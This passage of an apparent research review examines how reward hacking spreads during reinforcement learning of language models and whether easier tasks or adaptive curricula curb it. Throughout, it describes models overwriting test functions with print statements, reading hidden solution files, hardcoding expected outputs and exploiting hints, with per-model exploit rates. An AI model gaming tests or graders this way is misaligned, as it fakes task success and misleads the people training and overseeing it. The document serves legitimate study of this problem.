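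"Tuesday" also changed the rest of the story. Nine other tracked words became more or less common by over five percentage points, including "iron", which rose by 20 points. The model was writing a different type of story, in which a day of the week was less out of place. "Copper", which fits easily into a forest story as a copper key or copper-colored leaves, had almost no such effect.

Exploits of real loopholes can also start from habits a model already has. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that accept some wrong programs. It found that three unrelated models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before any reinforcement learning, and that the faulty tests then rewarded those outputs. This happened in a minority of the tasks where the models failed in the same way, but it means that faulty tests can accept a mistake that many models tend to make.

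However, the starting frequency alone doesn't determine how quickly an exploit spreads. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which two small Qwen3 models wrote programs for graders with a loophole, and measured when at least half of a step's attempts were hacks. A model that began with a higher rate of hacking sometimes took much longer to reach that point than one with a lower rate. Sampling more attempts per task could make a model reach it sooner. If 1% of attempts use an exploit, a group of 16 contains at least one about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time.

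The order of the tasks also mattered. Training on easy problems first led to widespread hacking sooner than many other orders did. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct attempts are rare and earn little reward compared with an exploit the model has already found. That would be consistent with premise 1, but it would also mean that a fixed schedule from easy to hard may only postpone the shortage of reward from correct solutions.

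An exploit can also spread more slowly when it is harder to carry out. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems whose prompts contained the answer. In one version the prompt stated the answer directly. In three others the model had to work it out in one, two or three steps, so that 12 might appear as 3×3+3. With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each additional step of calculation delayed this, but all four versions ended with a reward close to 1.0.

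The illustration accounts for both the delay and the outcome if an attempt to cheat works with probability s, which makes its advantage over honest work s − p instead of 1 − p. Harder hints reduce s at first, but practice raises it again. Even the longest hint was probably much easier to decode than the problem was to solve, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when cheating is harder than honest work. In that case s could stay below p, and training would discourage the exploit.

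The research group EleutherAI saw a similar delay when it trained GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits in programming problems and tested it on other kinds of exploit. Four kinds, generally among the more complicated, didn't appear until well into training but were common by the end. The earliest exploits looked accidental. In 62.5% of the 56 examined from an early stage, the model's reasoning contained no mention of exploiting anything, compared with 16.7% of 192 from a later stage. The training used worked examples instead of rewards, so the timing may differ in reinforcement learning, but the results suggest that a model can use an exploit by accident long before it reasons about doing so.

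### Failing at cheating, then succeeding

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) shows how a change in s can turn a failing exploit into a dominant one. Wu and Tang trained two models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, a replacement exploit that the prompt never suggested. Wu and Tang trained each model five times from different random starting points and saw the same three phases every time.

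During roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the test function, but most failed because the new tests still checked the program's output and the models' own programs couldn't pass them. Cheating earned little reward, and over the next 15 steps or so the models went back to trying to solve the problems, also with limited success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, but now they replaced the checks with statements that only printed a message. Any program could pass these tests, and successful cheating soon dominated.

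Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest work helped the models learn what a passing answer looks like. A simpler possibility is that some early attempts already used print statements, and that version took 25 steps to spread while the unsuccessful version died out. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an early fall in attempts to cheat is not evidence that a model has settled on honest work.

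To find out what drives the return to cheating, Wu and Tang limited how much honest success could influence training. Each step included 256 attempts, and they let at most 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 of the correct ones contribute to the update, depending on the run. In both models, the lower the limit, the shorter the honest phase and the sooner successful cheating began. Wu and Tang also tried easier problems, which kept one model honest but not the other.

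This is the most direct evidence for premise 1, because the problems, the tests and the exploit stayed the same while the reinforcement of honest work changed. It doesn't quite isolate the effect of honest reward on the choice to cheat, because reinforcing fewer correct attempts also makes honest skill grow more slowly, which lowers p later on. Both effects have the same implication for a curriculum, though.

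By the end of training without the limit, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of attempts and Llama in 78.9%. Cheating had also displaced the ability to solve the problems. When Wu and Tang removed access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems and Llama 1.9%, while copies trained without access from the start solved 15.2% and 6.8%. Wu and Tang note that they granted this access deliberately and that a production system would not normally be configured this way.

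Exploits can reinforce themselves as they become more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. It shows that, other things equal, training pushes a model harder toward accepted wrong answers when they already make up a larger share of all accepted answers. In a simplified learning problem with one decision per round, correctness improved when this share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

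A curriculum can change the starting share of rewarded attempts that are cheating, even if it leaves the exploit in place. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 5% of its attempts. If its honest success rate is also 5%, about half of its rewarded attempts are cheating. If easier tasks raise its honest success rate to 50%, only about a tenth are. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over from such a simple problem to a language model, but the calculation shows how easier tasks could matter most before an exploit has spread.

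A moderate honest success rate does not by itself stop an exploit from spreading. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems with the answers hidden in the prompts, the same type of loophole that Wang and colleagues used. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the training reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. On problems without the hidden answers, the model's average reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and to zero after two. At p = 0.5, a replacement exploit still has a normalized lead of 1, which was enough here for the exploit to displace honest solving.

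Exploits don't always spread quickly during training. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to exploit faulty graders on about 750 programming problems. Across many variations of reinforcement learning, the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In the run the researchers describe, measured hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of the measured hacking came from genuine but incorrect solutions that passed weak tests.

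EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another, but the environment may have mattered as much as the model. Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-8B, with the same loophole available on every problem, and it ended up cheating in 75.2% of its attempts. EleutherAI's problems had 26 kinds of exploit, each of which worked only on the matching grader. Separate exploits divide the reinforcement that a single shared loophole would concentrate on one behavior.

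## Task difficulty and the rate of cheating

If exploits spread when honest work earns little reward (premise 1), harder tasks should lead to more cheating. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some vary the difficulty of the training tasks and observe whether the model learns to cheat. Others give easy and hard tasks to a model whose parameters are fixed and count how often it cheats. Only the training experiments show what a model learns, but the tests on fixed models show how often a model tries exploits, which matters because training can only reinforce what a model already tries.

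### Easier training sets

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) make the closest comparison of training sets in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, using the same rewards as Wu and Tang's experiment. The model could again replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt gave the function's name, run_tests(), and if the model's program defined a function with that name, the grader used it instead.

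The untrained model first attempted each problem 16 times. Wong and colleagues used the results to build three training sets of 992 problems each. The hard set left out every problem that the model always solved, and the model's average success rate on this set was 20%. The medium set was a random sample of all the problems, with an average of 38%. The easy set contained the 992 easiest problems, with an average of 49%. The earlier formula for a replacement exploit converts these averages to normalized leads of about 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0. They trained the model ten times on each set, with the problems in a different order each time, for 400 steps of 256 attempts each.

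All ten runs on the hard set learned to cheat, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Cheating also began an average of about 70 steps later on the easy set. With only ten runs per set, all four runs that didn't cheat would be in the easy set about 4% of the time even if difficulty made no difference. The delay is stronger evidence of an effect, with a reported p-value below 0.001.

Wong and colleagues' measure slightly understates cheating on the easy set. They count a run as hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers, and easy problems produce more correct answers. A program that replaces the tests but also solves the problem counts as correct. In principle, a run in which the model replaced the tests every time but still solved 60% of the problems would not count as hacking. The model would be unlikely to keep solving that many, though, because correct code earns no extra reward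 once the tests are replaced.

Wong and colleagues continued all ten easy runs to 800 steps, about 13 passes through each run's training problems. Hacking rates and performance on a separate set of test problems barely changed, so the four honest runs were not just slow to find the exploit, at least on that timescale.

Training on easier problems also seemed to reduce the harm to a model's problem-solving when it learned to cheat. Among models that cheated, those trained on the easy set scored about 4 percentage points higher on average on the same test problems with the loophole closed.

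Wong and colleagues suggest that correct answers provide a competing signal that limits the exploit. The averages are also consistent with a slightly different explanation, that most of the harm comes from problems the model almost never solves. A lone exploit gets its largest advantage on those problems and no advantage on problems the model always solves. The easy set has fewer problems of the first kind and more of the second, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters for curriculum design because, if the problems the model almost never solves are the main cause, removing them might work as well as making the whole set easier.

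Raising the reward for honest work without changing the problems had less effect. In another comparison, Wong and colleagues rewarded the model for each test its program passed, instead of only for passing all of them. Cheating began slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and by the end the model cheated about as much. Partial credit looked more helpful in Prime Intellect's experiment with the planted word, but there the model could earn nearly all of the visible reward honestly, whereas a LeetCode program that passes half its tests still earns much less than one that replaces them.

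The comparison used one small model, which wrote its programs without reasoning first, and one loophole that the researchers knew about in advance. It didn't include a curriculum, because each run drew on a fixed set of problems throughout, regardless of what the model did. The paper recommends "using curriculum learning or decreasing dataset difficulty", but its experiments test only decreasing difficulty. Wu and Tang's results, in which easier problems kept one of two models from cheating, also suggest that easier training tasks make cheating less likely but don't reliably prevent it.

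### Harder tasks for finished models

To count how often a finished model cheats, a person or another model usually has to read through its attempts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by planting exploits so that a program can record every use. They gave models text versions of three games: the word-guessing game Wordle, the disk-moving puzzle Tower of Hanoi and the sliding-tile 15-puzzle. The models could also browse files, including one with the solution and another with the game's source code, which had a bug. The Wordle bug, for example, filled out any guess shorter than five letters with the correct letters of the secret word.

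Each game had five levels of difficulty. From the easiest to the hardest, Wordle went from six guesses to two, Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and the 15-puzzle from 5 random shuffling moves to 50. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each game ten times at each level. For most models and games, the share of attempts that used an exploit rose steadily with difficulty.

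With only ten attempts per level, a single game moves the rate by ten percentage points, so the general trend is more reliable than any one figure. The setup also made looking at the files attractive, because the prompt told models that file operations didn't count as turns and did not forbid opening other files. A model with two guesses left could keep reading files without using either guess, and some of these models may have thought this was allowed. Harder puzzles also take longer, which gives a model more chances to find the exploit, but this can't explain the trend in Wordle, where the harder versions are shorter.

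Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, use the same method on more realistic work. They took 89 command-line tasks in programming and system administration and added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests. For the analysis of difficulty, the prompt warned agents that the environment might contain a vulnerability and told them to avoid it. Agents still opened the files, and tended to do so more often on harder tasks.

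Tasks counted as easy here if the models took up to 5 minutes on average to solve them honestly, and as hard if the models took more than 15 minutes or none solved them. This measure is closer to the honest success rate than a person's guess at difficulty would be. But the trend is an average over five agents that behaved very differently. Of the 113 runs in which an agent cheated after this warning, 52 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so one model may account for much of the pattern. Half of the first exploits happened in the first quarter of a run, which looks more like an agent exploring its surroundings than cheating as a last resort.

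*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) has the best-controlled comparison. It tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had a standard version and a hard version. The hard version had more data, misleading extra files, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks, but the same available exploits. Successful honest attempts took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

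| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more often on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. For the two Claude models that never cheated on standard tasks, the increase is too small to mean much alone. Thaman's 95% confidence interval for their standard rate extends to 1.3%, which is above Opus 4.5's rate on the hard tasks. The evidence that harder tasks increase cheating is the consistency across models, which is slightly weaker than 13 separate results would be because all the models faced the same tasks. Something about the hard versions other than the extra work could have made every model more likely to cheat.

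Searching may be one reason cheating rises with task difficulty. More data and more misleading files give a model more reason to look around, and Thaman counts reading the grader's private files as an exploit. In one run, o3 listed the contents of a folder, found an index of the correct answers and copied them in two tool calls, whereas the honest route takes about eight.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains, where each step needs the previous step's output. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. The leveling off suggests that the amount of work isn't all that matters, since the rate should otherwise have kept climbing. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one whose result the model can't check for itself. The reward for honest work is then uncertain even for a model that can do it, and this uncertainty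 may encourage cheating as much as difficulty does.

### Exploits take ability too

In one set of measurements, by contrast, models cheated less on harder problems. Khalifa and colleagues took three models that had learned to cheat on their arithmetic game and tested them on two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode. The models could see up to three of the tests for each problem, and a typical exploit was to write the expected answers to those tests directly into the program. Depending on the model, exploits made up 17% to 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, but only 10% to 14% on LeetCode.

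Khalifa and colleagues think that cheating is harder to carry out successfully on LeetCode. Their rates leave out solutions that fail the visible tests, so failed attempts to cheat aren't counted. Honest solutions also fail more often on harder problems, which alone would raise the share of cheating, so the share falls only if successful cheating declines faster than honest success. In the model with the highest rate, there were about seven cheating solutions for every ten others on HumanEval, and about one for every ten on LeetCode. It's unclear from the rates whether the models failed at cheating more often or tried it less. The two collections also differ in style and subject, so this comparison is looser than Thaman's.

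The result is still consistent with the arithmetic behind premise 1, in which an exploit that succeeds at rate s has an advantage of s − p over honest work that succeeds at rate p. A harder task can lower both rates, but how much s falls depends on the exploit. Replacing the tests stays easy on hard problems, so it should become more attractive as difficulty rises, but writing a program that recognizes particular inputs may get harder along with the problem.

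Roth and colleagues tested how the difficulty of cheating affects its rate by keeping the game, Wordle, the same and varying how well the solution was hidden. They ran each model 30 times at each of six levels of concealment. At the lowest level, the prompt gave the location of the solution file. At the highest, the file was encrypted and placed in a crowded tree of folders, with the key stored elsewhere. Cheating fell as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time the prompt gave its location and never read it at the other levels.

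In Roth and colleagues' games, reading the solution file reliably raised models' win rates, but models that found a bug in the source code didn't always work out how to win with it. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the solution file. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

This complicates the case for a curriculum, because training that makes a model better at honest programming probably also makes it better at finding and using exploits. Premise 1 is about the gap between these two abilities, which general improvement doesn't necessarily narrow.

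### Moving on to hard tasks

The easy set in Wong and colleagues' experiment never became harder, but a real curriculum has to, since training is usually meant to teach the model things it can't yet do. Whether the benefit lasts depends on how much practice on the easy tasks improves honest success on the hard ones. If practice raises the honest success rate on a set like Wong and colleagues' hard one from 20% to 50% before the model reaches that set, the exploit's normalized lead falls by half. If the rate stays at 20%, the model faces the same pressure to cheat, only later. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's easy-to-hard runs showed that postponing the hard tasks is not enough.

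For some tasks, no preparation will raise the honest success rate very far. Even a perfect player would lose most games of Wordle with two guesses, because winning is mostly luck. A task with too short a time limit or a faulty description may have the same problem. If premise 1 is right, tasks like these encourage cheating however late they appear, so it would be better to leave them out of the curriculum or change them than to build up to them.

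The tests on finished models suggest that harder tasks make models try exploits more often. Harder tasks also lower the reward for honest work, so at promotion, training has more cheating to reinforce just when honest work earns the least reward. At Opus 4.5's rate of 1.2% on Thaman's hard tasks, a training step of 256 attempts would include about three exploits. Prime Intellect's planted words became common from much lower starting rates. The comparison is rough, because Thaman measured the rate outside training and not every exploit earns a reward.

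Starting with easy tasks is risky if an unintended strategy is even easier. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds where the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden measure, and sometimes made it worse. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy almost immediately, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. The prompts didn't state the goal, so the problem was partly that the models had to guess what the designers wanted. But the models failed because they explored too little, not because honest work was too hard, so making the tasks easier would not fix the failure.

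Curriculum designers also need to measure cheating again at each level. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o all had exploit rates below 1% on Thaman's standard tasks and above 1% on the hard versions. Passing an audit on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on harder ones, even if the loopholes stay the same.

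## Choosing tasks the model can partly solve

Premise 2 is that a curriculum can keep honest success within reach as tasks get harder. Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics and logic puzzles, where a program compares the model's answer with a known one and the model has no test files to tamper with, so the pass rate is a reasonable stand-in for p, the honest success rate. For the same reason, most of these studies show how well a choice of tasks builds ability but provide little evidence about cheating.

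### What learnability measures

A task's *learnability* is the variance of the model's success on it. An attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is p. A success lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it. Weighting the squared distances by their probabilities gives

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A task's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on it. Learnability is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Training works by comparing attempts at the same task, so a pair of attempts is useful only when their outcomes differ. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability.

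Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, connect learnability to how much a model can improve. In a small training step, expected reward rises by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, which points in the direction where reward rises fastest. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this squared length is at most the learnability multiplied by a factor that reflects how sensitive the model's answers are to its parameters. A model therefore learns nothing from a task with zero learnability, though high learnability doesn't guarantee that it will learn much.

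Foster and colleagues note that GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes learnability from their bound. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) find that learnability still matters in GRPO. Like Bay and Yearick, they write the update as √(p(1 − p)) times the contrast between rewarded and unrewarded attempts. The two results are compatible because the contrast can grow very large in the LILO bound when successes or failures are rare, whereas Mahrooghi and colleagues cap it. If the contrast is about the same size for every task, then without the division, the update for a task the model solves 10% of the time is 36% as large as for a task it solves half the time. With the division, it is 60% as large, so GRPO still favors tasks the model solves half the time, but less strongly.

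### LILO: picking individual questions

Foster and colleagues built a method on this idea that takes fewer than 20 lines to add to existing training software. At each step, the program draws four times as many questions as it needs, and the model attempts each one eight times. The program multiplies each question's share of successes by its share of failures, ranks the questions by the result, and trains the model on the top quarter. A question with four successes scores 0.25, a question with one success scores 0.11, and a question with none scores zero. Repeating this at every step keeps the selection matched to the model's current ability without needing difficulty labels.

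Foster and colleagues trained Rho-1B with PPO and with VinePPO, a variant that estimates the value of a partial answer by completing it several times. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. The baselines used the same algorithms with randomly drawn questions.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy, random questions | Test accuracy, LILO | Speed-up in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
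| PPO | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed problems) | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

The speed-up is the ratio of the steps each method needed to reach the baseline's best accuracy. It overstates the time saved, because the model also attempts questions that the program then discards. With PPO, these extra attempts lengthened a step from about 220 seconds to 280, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps roughly halves training time. GRPO had the smallest speed-up, as the theory would suggest, but that run also used a different model and different questions.

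The selected questions went from easy to hard without anyone imposing that order. Early in training on MATH, they tended to have short reference solutions, and later they tended to have longer ones, although the program never used the solutions to choose questions.

LILO did not help the model generalize better to new questions. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and selection left the ratio between them unchanged. Promoting the model based on training accuracy would have greatly overestimated its ability, even without an exploit. Learnable questions also became scarce as training accuracy rose, and the VinePPO run needed a pool twice as large to keep finding them.

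Foster and colleagues found, too, that high learnability doesn't guarantee progress. They applied LILO to Oat-Zero-1.5B, a model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Many questions still had high learnability, but training on them barely improved the model. An extreme case is a question about the result of a coin flip, which has the highest possible learnability and nothing to teach. (Regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the model's own, would be zero for this question.)

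### Self-Evolving Curriculum: picking categories

In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoid the discarded attempts by choosing among categories of task, such as difficulty levels, instead of individual questions. They treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Each category is a machine, and its payout is the average absolute value of the advantages it produces.

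With GRPO and rewards of 0 or 1, a success has an advantage of (1 − p)/σ and occurs with probability p, while a failure has an advantage of −p/σ and occurs with probability 1 − p. The average size is therefore 2p(1 − p)/σ. Since σ is √(p(1 − p)), the payout equals

2√(p(1 − p))

This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and falls to zero at either extreme. After each step, the program updates its estimate Q for every category it used:

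new Q = α × payout + (1 − α) × old Q

The constant α sets how quickly old results lose influence, which matters because results change as the model learns. The program then fills the next batch by drawing categories with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ). A low τ concentrates training on the category with the highest Q, and a high τ spreads it more evenly.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium tasks and 5% of hard tasks. Their sampling scores are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.44. With τ = 0.2, about 11% of the batch would be easy, 84% medium and 5% hard. As success on the medium tasks rises, their score falls and the hard tasks gain share, so the curriculum moves to harder tasks without a promotion threshold. The same rule can also bring back earlier tasks. If success on the easy tasks had reached 99% and then slipped to 80%, their score would rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

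Chen and colleagues compared this curriculum with random order and with a fixed easy-to-hard order, using GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics problems and three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model combines numbers to reach a target. In Zebra, it works out from clues who has which property. In ARC-1D, it infers a rule for transforming strings of numbers. For each puzzle, they trained the models on three difficulty levels and tested them on a fourth, harder one. For mathematics, they trained the models on MATH and used the 2024 AIME as the hardest test.

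| Hardest test | 3B: random | 3B: easy to hard | 3B: adaptive | 7B: random | 7B: easy to hard | 7B: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

The adaptive curriculum beat random order on all four tests with the smaller model, but on only two with the larger one. The gains on the AIME were about one problem out of 30. Chen and colleagues suggest that a curriculum helps stronger models less because they can already solve the harder problems. The fixed order did much worse than random order on Countdown, probably because the models trained too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

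In another experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on all three puzzles at once, with one category for each of the nine combinations of puzzle and difficulty. Its accuracy on the hardest Countdown problems collapsed partway through training under random order but remained stable under the adaptive curriculum. Final scores on the hardest Zebra and ARC-1D problems were also 6 and 8 percentage points higher with the curriculum. A curriculum may therefore help a model keep existing skills, even when it adds little to a single skill.

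### Negative results on easy-to-hard order

The most systematic test of ordering, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent benefit. It used artificial problems whose difficulty comes from their logical structure. Some were arithmetic word problems about people who exchange objects or compare how many they have. Others were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The researchers trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the easier levels and tested them on harder ones. They compared random order with four schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy, using the same number of updates for each. The differences between schedules were negligible compared with the effect of training itself, both in reinforcement learning and in training on worked solutions.

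In one set of word problems, Llama-3.2-1B trained on those that took one to five steps of inference. On problems with at least 11 steps, it scored 3% before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard. Llama-3.2-3B went from 44% to 87% with either order. Practice on easier problems greatly improved honest success on harder ones, which supports half of premise 2, but the models didn't need a curriculum to benefit, which counts against the other half.

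Random order worked even when the model could solve almost none of the hardest training problems at first. On a second type of word problem, Llama-3.2-1B began with 4% accuracy at the hardest training level and reached 94% under both schedules. Random order probably works because it acts as a curriculum, though a wasteful one. Every attempt in a group usually fails on a very hard problem, which gives no signal, so the easier problems dominate the updates until the model can solve some of the hard ones.

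If that explanation is right, the result may not carry over to environments with exploits. An exploit that works on the hard problems gives those groups a signal from the beginning, before honest attempts can succeed. Random order would then reinforce cheating on hard problems while the model is still learning the easy ones. Mordig and colleagues tested only fixed schedules, and they note that adapting the schedule to the model's performance could work better.

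Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested a staged curriculum by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. They sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training started with problems the model solved five to seven times and moved through overlapping bands to problems it solved one to three times. The model moved to the next band when 100 updates brought no clear improvement on a separate set of problems from the current band.

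| Training method | Average test accuracy, three runs |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.4% |
| Only problems solved 3 to 5 times out of 8 | 64.5% |
| All problems, fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to problems solved 2 to 4 times | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates on problems solved 1 to 3 times | 64.1% |

The staged curriculum beat ordinary training by 1.5 percentage points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test problems. It was ahead in all three runs, even though the comparison favored the other methods by using the best test score they reached at any point. But the methods also differed in the number of updates and the pool of problems, so the gain may not come from the staging alone.

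Li, Chen and Lu interpret the final drop as a sign that the curriculum had become too hard, but it could also have come from training for too long. In two of the three runs, another 100 updates on problems solved two to four times also reduced accuracy on separate problems from that band, by 9 and 12 percentage points. The drop after promotion would probably be more informative if the researchers had compared it with test scores from a model that was not promoted.

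Their measurements show why a fixed schedule goes out of date. Of 270 problems that the model initially solved between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time, only 56 were still in that range at the end of ordinary training, though most of those that left it returned at some point. Even so, the fixed easy-to-hard order beat ordinary training in every run, so outdated difficulty estimates don't necessarily ruin a curriculum.

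### Order or selection

An adaptive curriculum discards tasks that give no signal and moves from easier tasks to harder ones. Training only on medium problems, as one of the GSM8K runs did, isolates the effect of discarding, because the difficulty relative to the model never rises. Final accuracy was no better than with ordinary training, but the model reached it within 700 updates, in runs far shorter than the 7,473 steps of ordinary training. Attempts at rejected problems still used computing time.

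Mahrooghi and colleagues, by contrast, obtained clear gains from selecting questions without ordering them. They trained a second, smaller model to predict how widely the rewards for a question would vary. For each place in the batch, this predictor scored eight random questions. The program used the highest-scoring one 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that the predictor was also trained on questions it had scored too low. The predictor took up one of the eight processors, so the researchers made the training batches smaller.

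On OpenMathReasoning, a collection of more than 3 million problems, this method beat GRPO with random selection by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points for all five models tested. It needed 28% to 64% fewer steps to match GRPO's final accuracy. Across four different random starting points, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 44.5% with this method and 40.3% with GRPO. On Polaris, a collection of about 50,000 problems, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points.

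The GSM8K results may differ because that collection had fewer uninformative problems to discard. The model already succeeded in about 66% of its attempts there before training. How problems are selected also matters. On OpenMathReasoning, a competing method that chose questions with a predicted success rate near a target did worse than random selection for four of the five models.

Most of the reported speedup therefore seems to come from discarding uninformative tasks. The evidence that task order improves final ability is weaker and comes mainly from one small model. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because any rule that tracks the model's success rate will choose harder tasks as the model improves. A cleaner test would be to train on the tasks that such a rule selected, but in shuffled order.

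Choosing among tasks doesn't help a model learn those it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 256 attempts at each mathematics problem to find the edge of their ability. They then trained the models on worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, repeating the process three times. The share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The worked solutions came from a teacher model, so the gain doesn't show how much choosing tasks would help on its own. For premise 2, the result suggests that some tasks will stay out of reach unless the curriculum includes easier versions or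 demonstrations.

### Fast learning and safe learning

Learnability is highest when p is 0.5, but the lead of a replacement exploit shrinks as p rises. Raising the model's solve rate from 50% to 70% lowers learnability by 16% and reduces the exploit's normalized lead from 1 to 0.65. At 90%, the level at which RLVE raises the difficulty, learnability is 64% below its peak and the lead is 0.33. A designer worried about overwritten tests might therefore accept slower learning and choose tasks that the model usually solves. Bonus exploits don't require this tradeoff under GRPO, because they are weakest where learnability is highest.

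Slower learning also carries a risk, because if honest skill grows more slowly, p on the harder tasks stays low for longer and exploits have more time to spread there. We can't tell from the arithmetic which effect is larger. Wong and colleagues' experiment on training sets of different difficulty doesn't resolve this either, because the conflict arises at success rates above 49%, the model's average on the easiest set.

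Using learnability in an environment with exploits creates a more serious problem, because a program that selects tasks uses the pass rate, not p. If the model can't solve a task honestly and every attempt fails, LILO doesn't select it. Once one attempt in eight succeeds through an exploit, the task scores 0.11, the same as a task with seven honest successes in eight. When half the attempts succeed by cheating, it scores 0.25, the maximum, and gets top priority, although training on it reinforces only cheating.

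Keeping the pass rate at 50% can also lower the success rate of honest attempts, p, without anyone noticing. With no cheating, p is 0.5. If 25% of attempts use an exploit that always works, p is 0.33, and if 40% do, p is only 0.17. A curriculum that holds the pass rate steady while an exploit spreads will therefore choose harder and harder tasks, which increases the exploit's advantage over honest attempts. Calculating learnability from an audited pass rate would avoid this, as long as the audit detects the exploit.

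### Two studies that looked at exploitation

There is very little direct evidence on whether these curricula reduce reward hacking. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran the larger of two relevant studies, *Rubric Curriculum RL*, but their curriculum changes the grader instead of the tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with a language model judging the stories against a rubric, a list of criteria such as a clear plot. When the judge gave each story one score for the whole list, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version did not consistently improve. The trained model also repeated phrases more often and sometimes inserted non-English text.

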